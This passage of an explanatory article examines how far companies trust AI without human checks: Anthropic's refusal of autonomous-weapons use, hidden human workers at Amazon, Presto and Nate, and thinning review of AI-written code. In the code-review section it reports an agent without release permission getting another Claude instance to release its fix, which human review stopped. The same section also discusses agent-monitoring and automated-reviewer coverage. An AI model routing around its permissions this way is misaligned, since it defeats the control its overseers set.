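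Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the second exception in a statement on 26 February. He argued that today's best AI systems are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might someday be important for national defense. He did not object to partially autonomous weapons. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

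Pentagon officials replied that they had no intention of using AI for either purpose. They objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. The law gave them some discretion, since the department's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force but does not always require a person to approve each attack.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. The designation would keep military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

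OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night, accepting all lawful uses. The contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control, which OpenAI said meant the rules in force at signing. The company also kept its models in the cloud, rather than installing them on weapons, and arranged for its own security-cleared staff to stay involved. So OpenAI kept some human fallbacks, but required human control of weapons only where existing government rules did. It may have thought that keeping its models in the cloud would provide most of the protection, since a model that runs only in a distant data center is poorly suited to a drone that may lose its connection. The agreement therefore doesn't show that OpenAI trusted its models more than Anthropic trusted Claude.

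Anthropic sued in March 2026. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic was therefore shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies while the litigation continued.

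### Was the refusal a costly signal?

The refusal was costly, mainly because of the supply-chain label. The contract was worth at most 1.4% of the roughly $14 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by February, but the label might lead other customers to drop Claude to protect their own government business. Anthropic's finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Before the deadline, Hegseth had threatened to apply the label, so Anthropic knew roughly what it was risking.

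But Anthropic might have accepted the consequences of refusing even without doubting its models' reliability, because it had at least three other reasons to refuse. Its leaders may have objected on principle to machines that kill without human judgment. It sells itself as the careful AI company, and giving way in public would have hurt that reputation. And its researchers could easily find work elsewhere if they were unhappy. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, so opinion among the people it needs to recruit mattered too. The refusal also won it customers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend.

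A simple calculation shows how much these motives matter. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Anthropic privately considers its models too unreliable for autonomous weapons. A company that believed this would refuse with 90% probability. If a company that didn't believe it would refuse only 10% of the time, the refusal raises the observer's estimate to 90%. If principle, reputation and staff opinion would lead even a confident company to refuse 60% of the time, the estimate rises only to 60%. (The probabilities are invented, but the second case seems closer to the truth.)

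The surveillance exception is the best evidence for a high figure there. Anthropic refused the surveillance and weapons uses together and ran the same risk for both. Its objection to mass surveillance was mainly about civil liberties, a problem that a more reliable model would make worse. The company was therefore willing to endanger its government business at least partly for reasons unrelated to failure rates, and no outsider can tell how much of that risk it would have accepted for the weapons clause alone.

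Amodei's offer to help make the weapons more reliable suggests that he objected to their unreliability, since a company opposed in principle to autonomous weapons would not volunteer to improve them. But the offer was easy to make, and the department hadn't accepted it. Amodei's criticism of his own product is stronger evidence. Companies rarely tell a large customer that what they sell isn't good enough, and he could have avoided doing so by making a purely moral argument.

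Anthropic probably believed what it said about reliability, but this is limited evidence about its confidence in Claude. Few people in early 2026 thought language models were ready to choose targets alone, and the Pentagon said it had no plans to let them. The loss from a targeting failure is also enormous, so the break-even failure rate is tiny, and a developer could think its model very reliable and still refuse. In the same months, Anthropic was relying on Claude for much of its own programming, where mistakes do less harm.

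### Who asked, who paid and what ended the requirement

| Case | Who asked for the human | Who paid | What could end the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | PACCAR | Aurora | A truck without the prototype parts |
| Doctronic | Utah, using a plan in Doctronic's proposal | Doctronic | The state's judgment that the first phase was safe |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in lost business | A more reliable model, or another supplier |

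PACCAR and Utah could ask for as much human checking as they liked because somebody else paid for it. Anthropic bore much of the cost of insisting on a human, so its demand is better evidence of its own beliefs than Aurora's observer or Doctronic's doctors are of those companies' beliefs.

The AI's reliability was a poor guide to when these humans would be removed. Aurora's way to remove the person from the cab was to buy trucks from another company. Doctronic needs a decision from a state office that has published no threshold for making it. The Pentagon got rid of Anthropic's condition within a day by signing with OpenAI, although Claude's reliability had not changed.

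## Human checkers behind automated shopping: Amazon, Presto and Nate

PACCAR had asked for the people in Aurora's cabs, and Utah had asked for the people behind Doctronic's prescriptions, so both knew about them. Companies can hide human checkers more easily in automated shopping, because the checkers work in distant offices and the customer sees only a receipt. Amazon, the restaurant technology company Presto and the shopping app Nate all relied on human checkers. US authorities brought cases against Presto and Nate's founder, and the case documents quote internal messages about how little the software could do. These documents make it possible to compare a company's staffing directly with its private confidence, which is rare.

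### Amazon's 700 reviews per 1,000 sales

Just Walk Out is Amazon's system for charging shoppers without a checkout. A shopper scans a payment method at the entrance, cameras and weight sensors track what she takes, and Amazon charges her after she leaves. Amazon opened the first public store with the system in Seattle in 2018 and later installed it in its larger Amazon Fresh supermarkets.

In May 2023 The Information reported that, as of mid-2022, more than 1,000 people in India worked on Just Walk Out, labeling video to train the software and double-checking some purchases. The system needed about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, while Amazon's internal target was 20 to 50, according to the summary in *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*.

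The Information later wrote that Amazon disputed the headcount but acknowledged both kinds of work. In its fullest reply, in April 2024, Amazon called reports that the system relied on people watching remotely "erroneous". It said that its staff label real and computer-generated shopping data, as most AI companies do, and that software produces the receipts without anyone watching live video. According to a Gizmodo article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a spokesperson added that staff validate "a small minority" of visits, those in which the software can't determine what someone bought.

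In *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* (Del Rey, 2024), Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice president who helped invent the system, said that people check purchases when the software's confidence falls below a threshold. They also check a sample of purchases near the threshold, because the system "can't audit itself". Kumar agreed that Amazon had labeled "a significant portion" of transactions when it first opened large stores, but said this was to train the software and not part of producing receipts. He thought the figure of 700 sounded high, but would not say what share of receipts people reviewed.

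His colleague Jon Jenkins went further, saying in Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn't Killing Just Walk Out* that claims of heavy human involvement, including the 1,000 workers in India, had "no factual basis". His denial is too strong, given what Amazon had already acknowledged.

### How both accounts can be right

The Information counted reviews, while Amazon's spokesperson referred to visits. Theo Wayt, who broke the story, explained in KUOW's *Is Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' technology powered by AI* that a review could concern somebody who picked up an item and put it back. One visit could therefore produce several reviews. If every reviewed visit had one review, people checked 70% of visits. If reviewed visits averaged seven reviews, which is possible on a large grocery trip, people checked 10% of visits, and "a small minority" is a fair description.

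The dates differ too. The 700 figure is from mid-2022, when the large stores were fairly new, and Amazon says the share of sales needing review has fallen since. Kumar also suggested that some of the 700 may have been training work that didn't affect anyone's bill.

A workforce of 1,000 could have spent most of its time either checking sales or labeling data. Suppose, for illustration, that 75 stores each made 1,000 sales a day and each review took two minutes. At the 2022 review rate, checking would have filled about 310 full-time jobs, leaving more than two thirds of the workers free to label data. If each review took five minutes, checking would have filled about 770.

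Slow receipts suggest human review but don't prove it. Fortune (2024) reports that they arrived from a few minutes to hours after a shopper left, and KUOW attributes the delay to reviewers going over the footage. But Amazon wrote in its reply that it was developing computing equipment and algorithms to make receipts faster, so the software probably caused some of the delay.

The real disagreement is about how many purchases needed a person before Amazon could charge for them. Only Amazon has that number.

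### How the story changed in 2024

The figures attracted little attention until April 2024, nearly a year later, when other outlets repeated them in reporting that Amazon was removing Just Walk Out from its American Fresh stores. The original figure was 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, but Gizmodo reported that 700 of every 1,000 sales were reviewed. Pixel Envy's *Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Technology Is an Illusion* quotes Gizmodo's claim that Amazon had moved its cashiers off-site, where they "watched you as you shopped", although the workers labeled video and checked difficult cases rather than watching shoppers live.

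Wayt thought that online pundits who had praised AI for 18 months were now looking for ways to discredit it. Forrester compared the coverage to a game of telephone and suspected that recent stories about humans helping driverless cars had made this one easier to believe.

Axios' *Amazon's no-checkout flop shows AI's limits* (2024) concluded much more broadly that AI was not ready to operate on its own in busy physical settings such as grocery stores or roads. Amazon's retreat from one kind of store was not good evidence about cars, and Waymo was already carrying passengers without drivers by then, although with remote assistants. Waymo's later record makes the claim about roads look like a poor forecast.

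### Why the target matters more than the headcount

An outsider can't tell whether Amazon's 1,000 people in India are many or few. A better comparison is with Amazon's internal target, which was how much human review the company hoped to need. The actual rate was 14 to 35 times higher. Both numbers count the same thing, whereas Cruise's figures were hard to interpret because their units differed. Even if a "review" sometimes meant very little, it presumably meant equally little in the target.

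On the assumptions above, meeting the target would have taken between 9 and 22 full-time reviewers instead of 310. So whoever set the target expected human checkers to become a minor part of the operation, and by mid-2022 Amazon knew that this had not happened. In September 2023 an Amazon executive still compared the technology behind Just Walk Out to "magic" in a press release, as The Information noted.

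Amazon may not have expected to meet its target, though, because managers sometimes set goals they expect to miss, thinking an ambitious goal will make people work harder. The gap between target and result also depends as much on how ambitious the target is as on how well the software works. A company that aimed for 700 reviews and got 700 would have no gap, but its system would be no more reliable than Amazon's. The gap is best read as a measure of disappointment. An outsider would need the review rate at several dates to judge whether Amazon should have stayed disappointed, and Amazon has given only the direction of the trend.

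The gap is also a poor measure of cost. If a reviewer earns $5 an hour and spends two minutes on each review, 700 reviews per 1,000 sales cost about 12 cents a sale. A cashier who earns $15 an hour and spends three minutes on each customer costs 75 cents a sale. At $5 an hour, 1,000 workers would cost about $10 million a year, while *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* puts the computing bill for training and running the system in the hundreds of millions. It also mentions 2,000 technologists, who must have cost far more than the 1,000 workers in India but got much less attention.

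### Where Amazon kept the system

Amazon removed Just Walk Out from 28 Amazon Fresh stores in the United States and two Whole Foods stores, but kept it in its small Amazon Go shops and its British Fresh stores. It was also selling the system to other companies, which used it in more than 140 locations in April 2024, mostly small shops in places such as stadiums, airports and hospitals. Amazon planned to more than double that number within the year.

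The company's main explanation was that people doing a large grocery shop want to see a running total and know whether their coupons worked. Its Dash Cart, a shopping cart with a scanner and a screen, shows both. Kumar also acknowledged to GeekWire that the many cameras and sensors in a large store were a significant cost. A larger store needs more cameras to cover its floor, but it needs more carts only if it has more shoppers.

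An Amazon spokesman gave Del Rey another reason, more directly related to reliability. Amazon was changing the layout and product range of its Fresh stores, and Just Walk Out would have needed significant retraining. Retraining requires more labeling, so people would have had to do that work again each time a store rearranged its shelves. Jenkins said the system needed little or no human help in small shops with nearly identical layouts.

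If Jenkins was right, human work per sale would fall when Amazon left the large stores, even if the software never improved. Kumar told GeekWire that human involvement was falling because the algorithms had become more accurate, and that Amazon could open so many stores at once only because of this. Both effects could be real. Tracking the review rate in a single small shop over time would distinguish them, since the average across all stores could fall for either reason.

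Amazon's plan to double the number of third-party locations is decent evidence that it trusted the system in small shops. If the system had needed hundreds of human reviews per 1,000 sales there, with receipts arriving hours late, Amazon would have had trouble persuading stadiums to install a second store. Seattle's Lumen Field went from two Just Walk Out stores to nine.

### Presto's drive-through orders

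Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that talks to drive-through customers and takes their orders. The fullest account of how it worked is *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, an order the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued on 14 January 2025. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Presto first used software from another company, Hi Auto, and began deploying its own in September 2022. Presto's software turned the customer's speech into text. An agent, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order, and the system then spoke a confirmation to the customer. The software could not process any order without an agent, so the agents had no automated orders to check and were hardly a fallback.

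| Software behind Presto Voice | Orders that needed an off-site agent | What Presto claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Hi Auto's, from late 2021 | Presto did not know in detail | 95–99% "automated order completion" |
| Presto's own, from September 2022 | 100% | No human order taking, and "non-intervention" above 95% |
| Presto's improved version, on trial from June 2023 | About 70% | Over 95% of orders without human intervention |

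Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* dates the claim in the last row to August 2023, which is later than the statements the SEC's order covers. At the time, most restaurants using Presto's own software still had the original version.

Presto's "non-intervention" rate counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. The rate would still be 100% if an agent in Manila entered every order. It was a sensible number to show restaurant owners, who want to know how much work their employees will save. Investors needed to know how much work the agents did, because a company that must hire more agents for each new restaurant has very different prospects from one that only runs more software. Presto also did worse than it had claimed, even by its own definition. In December 2023 it disclosed that its own software averaged 85% and reached 95% or more at only some restaurants.

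The SEC used messages from Presto's executives as evidence that the company knew all this. In January 2022 one executive wrote that with humans in the loop "accuracy is not a major concern", and that Presto would switch to its own software only once it had "nailed" the human part. That October a senior executive warned colleagues against quoting an "automation rate" to customers, because the term implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 another objected that Presto was telling investors about 95% accuracy while the AI was "doing NONE of the work".

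Presto's executives trusted the software and people together but had no confidence in the software alone, and they staffed accordingly, paying for an agent on every order. An outsider who knew about the agents could easily have inferred what the executives believed, but Presto did not disclose the agents until October 2023, after learning that the SEC was investigating. One analyst who covered the company's shares did not know how many orders involved people until a further disclosure that November.

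The SEC (2025) ordered Presto to stop violating securities law but imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and corrections. According to the order, the agency also considered Presto's finances. These were poor, and Nasdaq had suspended trading in the shares in August 2024. In December, a group of investors bought Presto's assets and invested $18 million, and the business continued as Presto Phoenix, according to Mira (2025) in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*.

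Although Presto's earlier system needed a person for every order, Verdict Foodservice describes a later version, "Pure AI", that uses no off-site agents and hands an order to restaurant staff when it cannot finish alone. How often it does so matters a great deal, and Presto's "non-intervention" rate, which was not the right measure for the earlier system, would be the right one for this version.

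### Nate's automation rate

Nate promised that its app would let people buy from any online shop with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI selected the size, entered the payment and delivery details, and confirmed the purchase. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC sued him. He has pleaded not guilty, and the claims below are allegations.

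In February 2020 an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger for Nate's failure rate "in terms of when a human needs to get involved". According to the SEC's complaint (2025), he replied that the success rate ranged from 93% to 97%, and exceeded 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's customers. The fund invested $4 million five weeks later. The SEC alleges that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing virtually every order by hand.

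The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York put Nate's true automation rate at "effectively zero percent" in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. Nate had bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but the technology never worked consistently. In the fall of 2021, Saniger allegedly had engineers build simple "bots" to handle some holiday orders, after telling investors that Nate did not use them.

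Amazon's software produced at least a good share of its receipts without human help, while Nate's completed almost no purchases. Yet Nate employed only hundreds of these contractors, compared with the 1,000 people Amazon reportedly had in India, so headcount alone would make Nate look more automated.

Trying the product didn't help investors much either. An employee of the fund successfully bought something through the app before the fund invested. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave staff a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers would complete their orders promptly. He had told another fund that an average order took 10 seconds, much less than a person needs. An investor who placed orders from an email address that wasn't on the list and timed them might have noticed that they took longer.

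The most striking evidence of what Saniger knew is a message of 11 June 2021, in which an employee who worked on automation told him that the rate was "essentially zero". The message came more than 15 months after he gave the 93–97% figure, so it can't show by itself what he believed in February 2020. For that period the SEC relies on regular updates from his engineering leads, who told him at various times that they had not yet developed working AI. Prosecutors also allege that Saniger concealed the automation rate by restricting access to a dashboard that displayed it and telling employees to keep it secret because it was a "trade secret".

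Saniger's exact wording may matter at a trial. He gave the 93–97% range for "the automation piece only" and assumed that Nate's users fairly represented "the entire world", so a defense lawyer could present it as an estimate for hypothetical customers. But the question was about the failure rate "today", and his answer is hard to reconcile with an automation rate near zero.

He also sold $3 million of his own shares that June, the month of the message. Founders often sell some shares when their company raises money, so the sale is only weak evidence that he had lost faith in Nate. He hired data scientists, which suggests that he may have expected the AI to work eventually.

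Nate raised over $42 million in all. In June 2022 The Information questioned its use of AI. The company then failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly everything. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). By mid-2026 the judge had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a conference for 5 November. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* describes the case as the first AI disclosure case to head for trial instead of a settlement.

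### What the law prohibits

Neither case treats the use of hidden workers as an offense. The SEC's order did not require Presto to dismiss its agents, and most of its restaurants were still using them for every order when the company corrected its statements. The charges against Saniger concern what he told investors. The remedies sought in the SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) include repayment of his gains, penalties and a ban on serving as a company director.

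Section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which the SEC applied to Presto, covers false statements and also true ones that mislead because they leave out an important fact. Presto's "non-intervention" rate could have been accurate about restaurant staff and still misled investors who did not know about the human agents.

The Presto and Saniger cases require different proof of what people knew. Negligence is enough under Section 17(a)(2), so the SEC did not have to show that anyone at Presto meant to deceive, and the executives' messages showed more than it had to prove. Against Saniger, the SEC also alleges knowing or reckless fraud under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, and prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he intended to defraud. The restricted dashboard and the message about the "essentially zero" rate therefore matter much more in his case than similar evidence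 did in Presto's.

Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated Cruise, sees nothing new in the legal theory behind these cases. It compares them to the Theranos case, in which the blood-testing company ran most of its samples on modified commercial machines while promoting its own. The firm advises companies to take particular care with "concrete, verifiable metrics". It notes that investors filed 16 private class actions over AI claims in 2025, up from seven in 2023.

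A company can follow that advice by publishing accurate numbers or by publishing none. Amazon declined to say how many receipts people reviewed, so it had no public figure to defend. Waymo and Tesla withheld figures about their remote staff as trade secrets, the same reason Saniger allegedly gave his own employees. Waymo and Tesla may well have been sincere, but outsiders can't tell from the refusal alone.

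## Human review of AI-written code at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have been more open than Amazon, Waymo or Tesla about how often people step in, and have said how much of their own code AI writes. Both companies use the systems they build, so they pay for the human reviewers and suffer much of the damage when a bug gets through. That should make their choices about review unusually informative. But a company may stop checking AI-written code because there is too much for its engineers to read, even if it has not come to trust the AI.

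### From a request to running software

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Once a person has decided what a change should do, the agent edits files and runs commands, and a person can approve each action. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) described that approval step in June, two months before Anthropic made automated approval the default.

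The finished change becomes a pull request, which others can read and comment on before it is merged (added) into the shared code. Automated tests run on it, and traditionally a colleague reads it. The company then releases the software and watches for faults.

Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, describes who does what at each stage there.

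| Stage | What Claude does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Assesses the project's security risks | Set the goal, and approve their own projects if Claude rates the risk as low |
| Writing | Writes the code and checks it for security flaws | Direct the agents |
| Review | Several agents, each with a narrow focus, read the change | Read regulated or critical code, and a sample of the automated approvals |
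| After release | Diagnoses faults and drafts fixes | Review the fixes, alongside a separate agent |

Clinton writes that engineers own the "final approval" of changes. But he also describes automated approvals, with people checking only a sample weighted toward riskier changes. The engineer accountable for a low-risk change may therefore never have read it.

The remaining human checks do catch problems. After a model upgrade, an agent that lacked permission to release its own fix asked another Claude instance to release it. Human review stopped the fix. Clinton concluded that security teams should limit what an agent can reach, including other agents, rather than rely on its instructions.

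### How much the models write

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and it is probably an underestimate because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include files that other software generated. OpenAI's Greg Brockman has also given a figure of 80% for his company.

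The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It is still the right number for considering review, because reviewers have to read the code whether or not it was useful.

Anthropic measures how much of the work AI does, as distinct from how much of the code it writes, on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, through assistance and collaboration to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, AI "leads" by "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects and approves. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work Anthropic measured was at the level of collaboration or above, and none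 was fully autonomous.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that to get these numbers, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude instance assigned the level. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the 26% would be too high. This bias would distort the rise since February less, provided the grader stayed the same.

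### OpenAI's interventions

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) groups its researchers' tasks by how long each would take a person and reports that agents' success rates generally rose in several of these groups between January and July 2026. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in the research organization, up from less than one before June. People still set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

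Fortune (2026) called this picture "unusually granular". The grouping by length matters because the overall intervention rate can rise even as the agents improve. Suppose that people intervene in 10% of short tasks and 50% of long ones, and that one task in ten is long. The overall rate is then 14%. If the agents improve and those rates fall to 8% and 40%, researchers may well hand over more long tasks. If four tasks in ten are now long, the overall rate rises to about 21%.

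Even within one group, a low intervention rate is ambiguous. A researcher may leave an agent alone because its work is fine or because she hasn't looked. Anthropic's figures have the same weakness. The company reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, and that staff correct Claude less and less. A Claude model judges each session and counts it as successful only if the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections. Claude has surely improved, since its scores on outside benchmarks have also risen fast. But engineers who stop reading the code also stop correcting it, so some of the 50-point gain could come from less attentive users.

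### More code than people can read

An empty driver's seat in a robotaxi is usually better evidence of the developer's beliefs than an occupied one, because the developer doesn't have to remove the driver. Unread code doesn't necessarily show confidence, because engineers may lack the time to read it. Suppose that in 2024 each Anthropic engineer wrote 100 lines a day and spent half an hour reading 100 lines by a colleague. If everyone's output rose to eight times that, reading with the same care would take four hours a day. Engineers who don't have four hours will read faster or skip some changes, whatever they think of Claude.

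Anthropic has acknowledged that this happened. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announces an automated reviewer, explains that output per engineer had tripled in a year, that review had become a bottleneck and that many pull requests were getting "skims rather than deep reads". (The last point came from its customers, but Anthropic gave the same bottleneck as its own reason for wanting the tool.)

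By the break-even rule from the first section, a laboratory could rationally stop reviewing code that it trusts no more than before. Suppose a review takes half an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour and catches half of serious bugs, each of which costs the company $10,000. Review then pays for itself if at least one change in 100 has a serious bug. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent thought that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was smaller, but if the median respondent was right, half an hour of review now displaces four times as much work. That raises the cost of a review, c, to $200 and the break-even rate to one in 25. If changes have also grown longer, so that half an hour catches only a quarter of the bugs, the break-even rate is about one in 12. The company would then be right to stop reviewing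 code in which one change in 20 has a serious bug, five times the rate that used to justify a review.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects statements from staff that sound more like overload than confidence. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code and that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of model-driven research. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said there was "really no choice" but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read the first one's output. Roon thought that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

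These remarks come from a handful of people who chose to speak, and Selsam was writing a personal statement about AI risk. Losing the will to check could also reflect confidence, since people lose interest in checking work that is nearly always right. But if a company had removed human readers purely out of confidence, its employees would be unlikely to make remarks like roon's.

### Fewer comments per line in open-source projects

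Outsiders can't see how Anthropic and OpenAI review their private code, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public code in 2,135 GitHub repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI. They compared the first three months of 2024, before programming agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests. The researchers counted only reviews and comments made within eight weeks of submission, because older pull requests had had more time to collect them.

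They identified AI-written changes by the marks that some tools leave, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had such a mark. The true share must be higher, because some tools leave no mark by default and a common way of merging changes erases marks.

The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, the number of comments that human reviewers wrote per thousand lines fell by more than half:

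| Type of change | Share with a human review | Human comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | About 80%, as in early 2024 | 46% of the early 2024 rate |
| Detected AI use | Typically about 8 points lower | 36% of the early 2024 rate |

The 8-point gap disappears when larger teams count for more in the average. So an organization that reported only how many of its changes humans reviewed would have shown almost no decline, even though reviewers' comments became much sparser.

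Review was less common for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and under 30% by the spring of 2026, although the drop was smaller in projects active throughout that period. The accounts' share of all merged changes tripled to 15%. Bodkin and colleagues call them "fleet operators" but chose them by volume alone and did not check how many used AI.

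The rise in code and the fall in comments per line suggest that reviewers are overloaded. If a contributor submits 2.83 times as much code and each line gets 46% as many comments, the contributor's work still gets about 1.3 times as many comments in total. For contributors with detected AI use, the same calculation gives about 1.1. Both results are rough because they multiply a median by an average. Reviewers seem to be commenting about as much as before, but on nearly three times as much code. If they had come to trust the code, they would more likely have commented less. Comments per line also fell almost as much on changes with no sign of AI, as one would expect if reviewers were short of time, but many of those changes may have contained AI-written code that the study failed to detect.

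Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves no comment, and the count excludes general remarks in a review's summary. The line counts include automatically generated files, which nobody needs to read closely, so a growing number of such files would lower the rate by itself. Bodkin and colleagues accept that a change in such measures doesn't prove that understanding has declined. They also note that open-source projects differ from the private work of the leading laboratories. The laboratories use agents more heavily, which probably increases the pressure on reviewers, but they have more money to spend on the problem.

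### The case for reading less

Human review was never very reliable. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past incidents at claude.ai, its chatbot site, and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible, all of which had escaped whatever checks existed at the time. The evidence for software is even stronger in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, where a classifier caught far more dangerous commands than users did.

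The incident test is good evidence for adding an automated reviewer but not for replacing people with one, because it left out the bugs that human reviewers caught before they could cause incidents. Suppose that people catch 60 of every 100 bugs and the other 40 each cause one incident. If people keep reviewing, an automated reviewer that catches a third of those 40 reduces the number of incidents to about 27. If it replaces them, the result also depends on how many of the 60 it would catch. If it caught 90% of them, there would be about 33 incidents, compared with 40 when people review alone. If it caught only a third, there would be about 67.

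Clinton says Anthropic's review agents can draw on records of past incidents. Anthropic does not say whether the reviewer in the test had records of the incidents it was tested on. Access to those records would have made the test too easy.

Clinton also argues that several narrow reviewers are better than one general one because they don't share blind spots. The benefit depends on how different the reviewers are. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of bugs will together miss 9% if their mistakes are independent, but 30% if they miss the same ones. Agents that run on the same model, or on the model that wrote the code, are probably somewhere in between.

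A better argument for reducing human review is that it lets people concentrate on the changes that matter most. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a week and has 100 hours to review them. Fifty changes are risky, and 10% of those have a serious bug, compared with 0.2% of the rest. Spreading the time evenly gives each change six minutes. If that catches 10% of serious bugs, the team finds about 0.7 a week. Spending two hours on each risky change and none on the others might catch 70% of the risky changes' serious bugs, or 3.5 a week. People would then read 5% of the changes instead of all of them and find about five times as many serious bugs.

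Anthropic's process resembles the second approach. It sorts code by risk, and some entire codebases require strict human approval. It also tests new automated reviewers before relying on them. At first these reviewers only post comments for people to approve, much as Doctronic's software began with doctors checking every renewal, and staff try to slip malicious changes past them. Clinton also cites the software company Intercom, which approves 19% of its pull requests automatically and reported that it doubled its releases while downtime from faulty changes fell 35%. Anthropic sells these review tools, so Clinton had an incentive to choose a flattering example. Still, a company that was merely overwhelmed would be less likely to test its automated reviewers first.

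Anthropic clearly chooses to limit human review at one point in the process. Software that monitors its agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look and passes the 50 with the highest priority to people. At half an hour each, reading them would take 25 hours a week, less than one full-time job. Anthropic could easily have people read ten times as many, so it presumably thinks that the automated ranking is good enough or that the next few hundred would not be worth the time. Whether it is right depends on what is in the transcripts that people don't read.

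### Asking engineers to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" to test directly whether the people responsible for AI-written work understand it. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering and study it without telling the team. They then ask the team, at short notice, to explain the work in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display files but not to analyze the work or answer questions.

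At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how it made its decisions, and must know the results well. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge. If the team fails, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release systems. Teams can appeal.

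In a fictional example, which Claude drafted and the researchers edited, a team describes the design of its automated testing system well, and people have reviewed every pull request on time. When an auditor asks what happens to a test run that stops early, the team leader answers that the system excludes it from the ranking. A colleague looks at the code and finds that the system fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first.

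The number of audits could be small. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, by the same arithmetic as for Doctronic's 250 reviews. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits, so auditors looking for rarer problems would need to pick suspicious projects instead of random ones. Nobody has yet run a trial of such audits, but Bodkin and colleagues estimate that one with 22 audits would take two auditors three months and use about 150 hours of the laboratory's staff time.

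The researchers consider several objections. The notice is short because teams might cram for the meeting. Auditors who depend on the laboratory for income or access might go easy on it, so the researchers would prefer that the laboratory not choose its auditors. Because an engineer who fails to explain an agent's code could easily become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the proposal makes the team collectively responsible and forbids punishing individuals.

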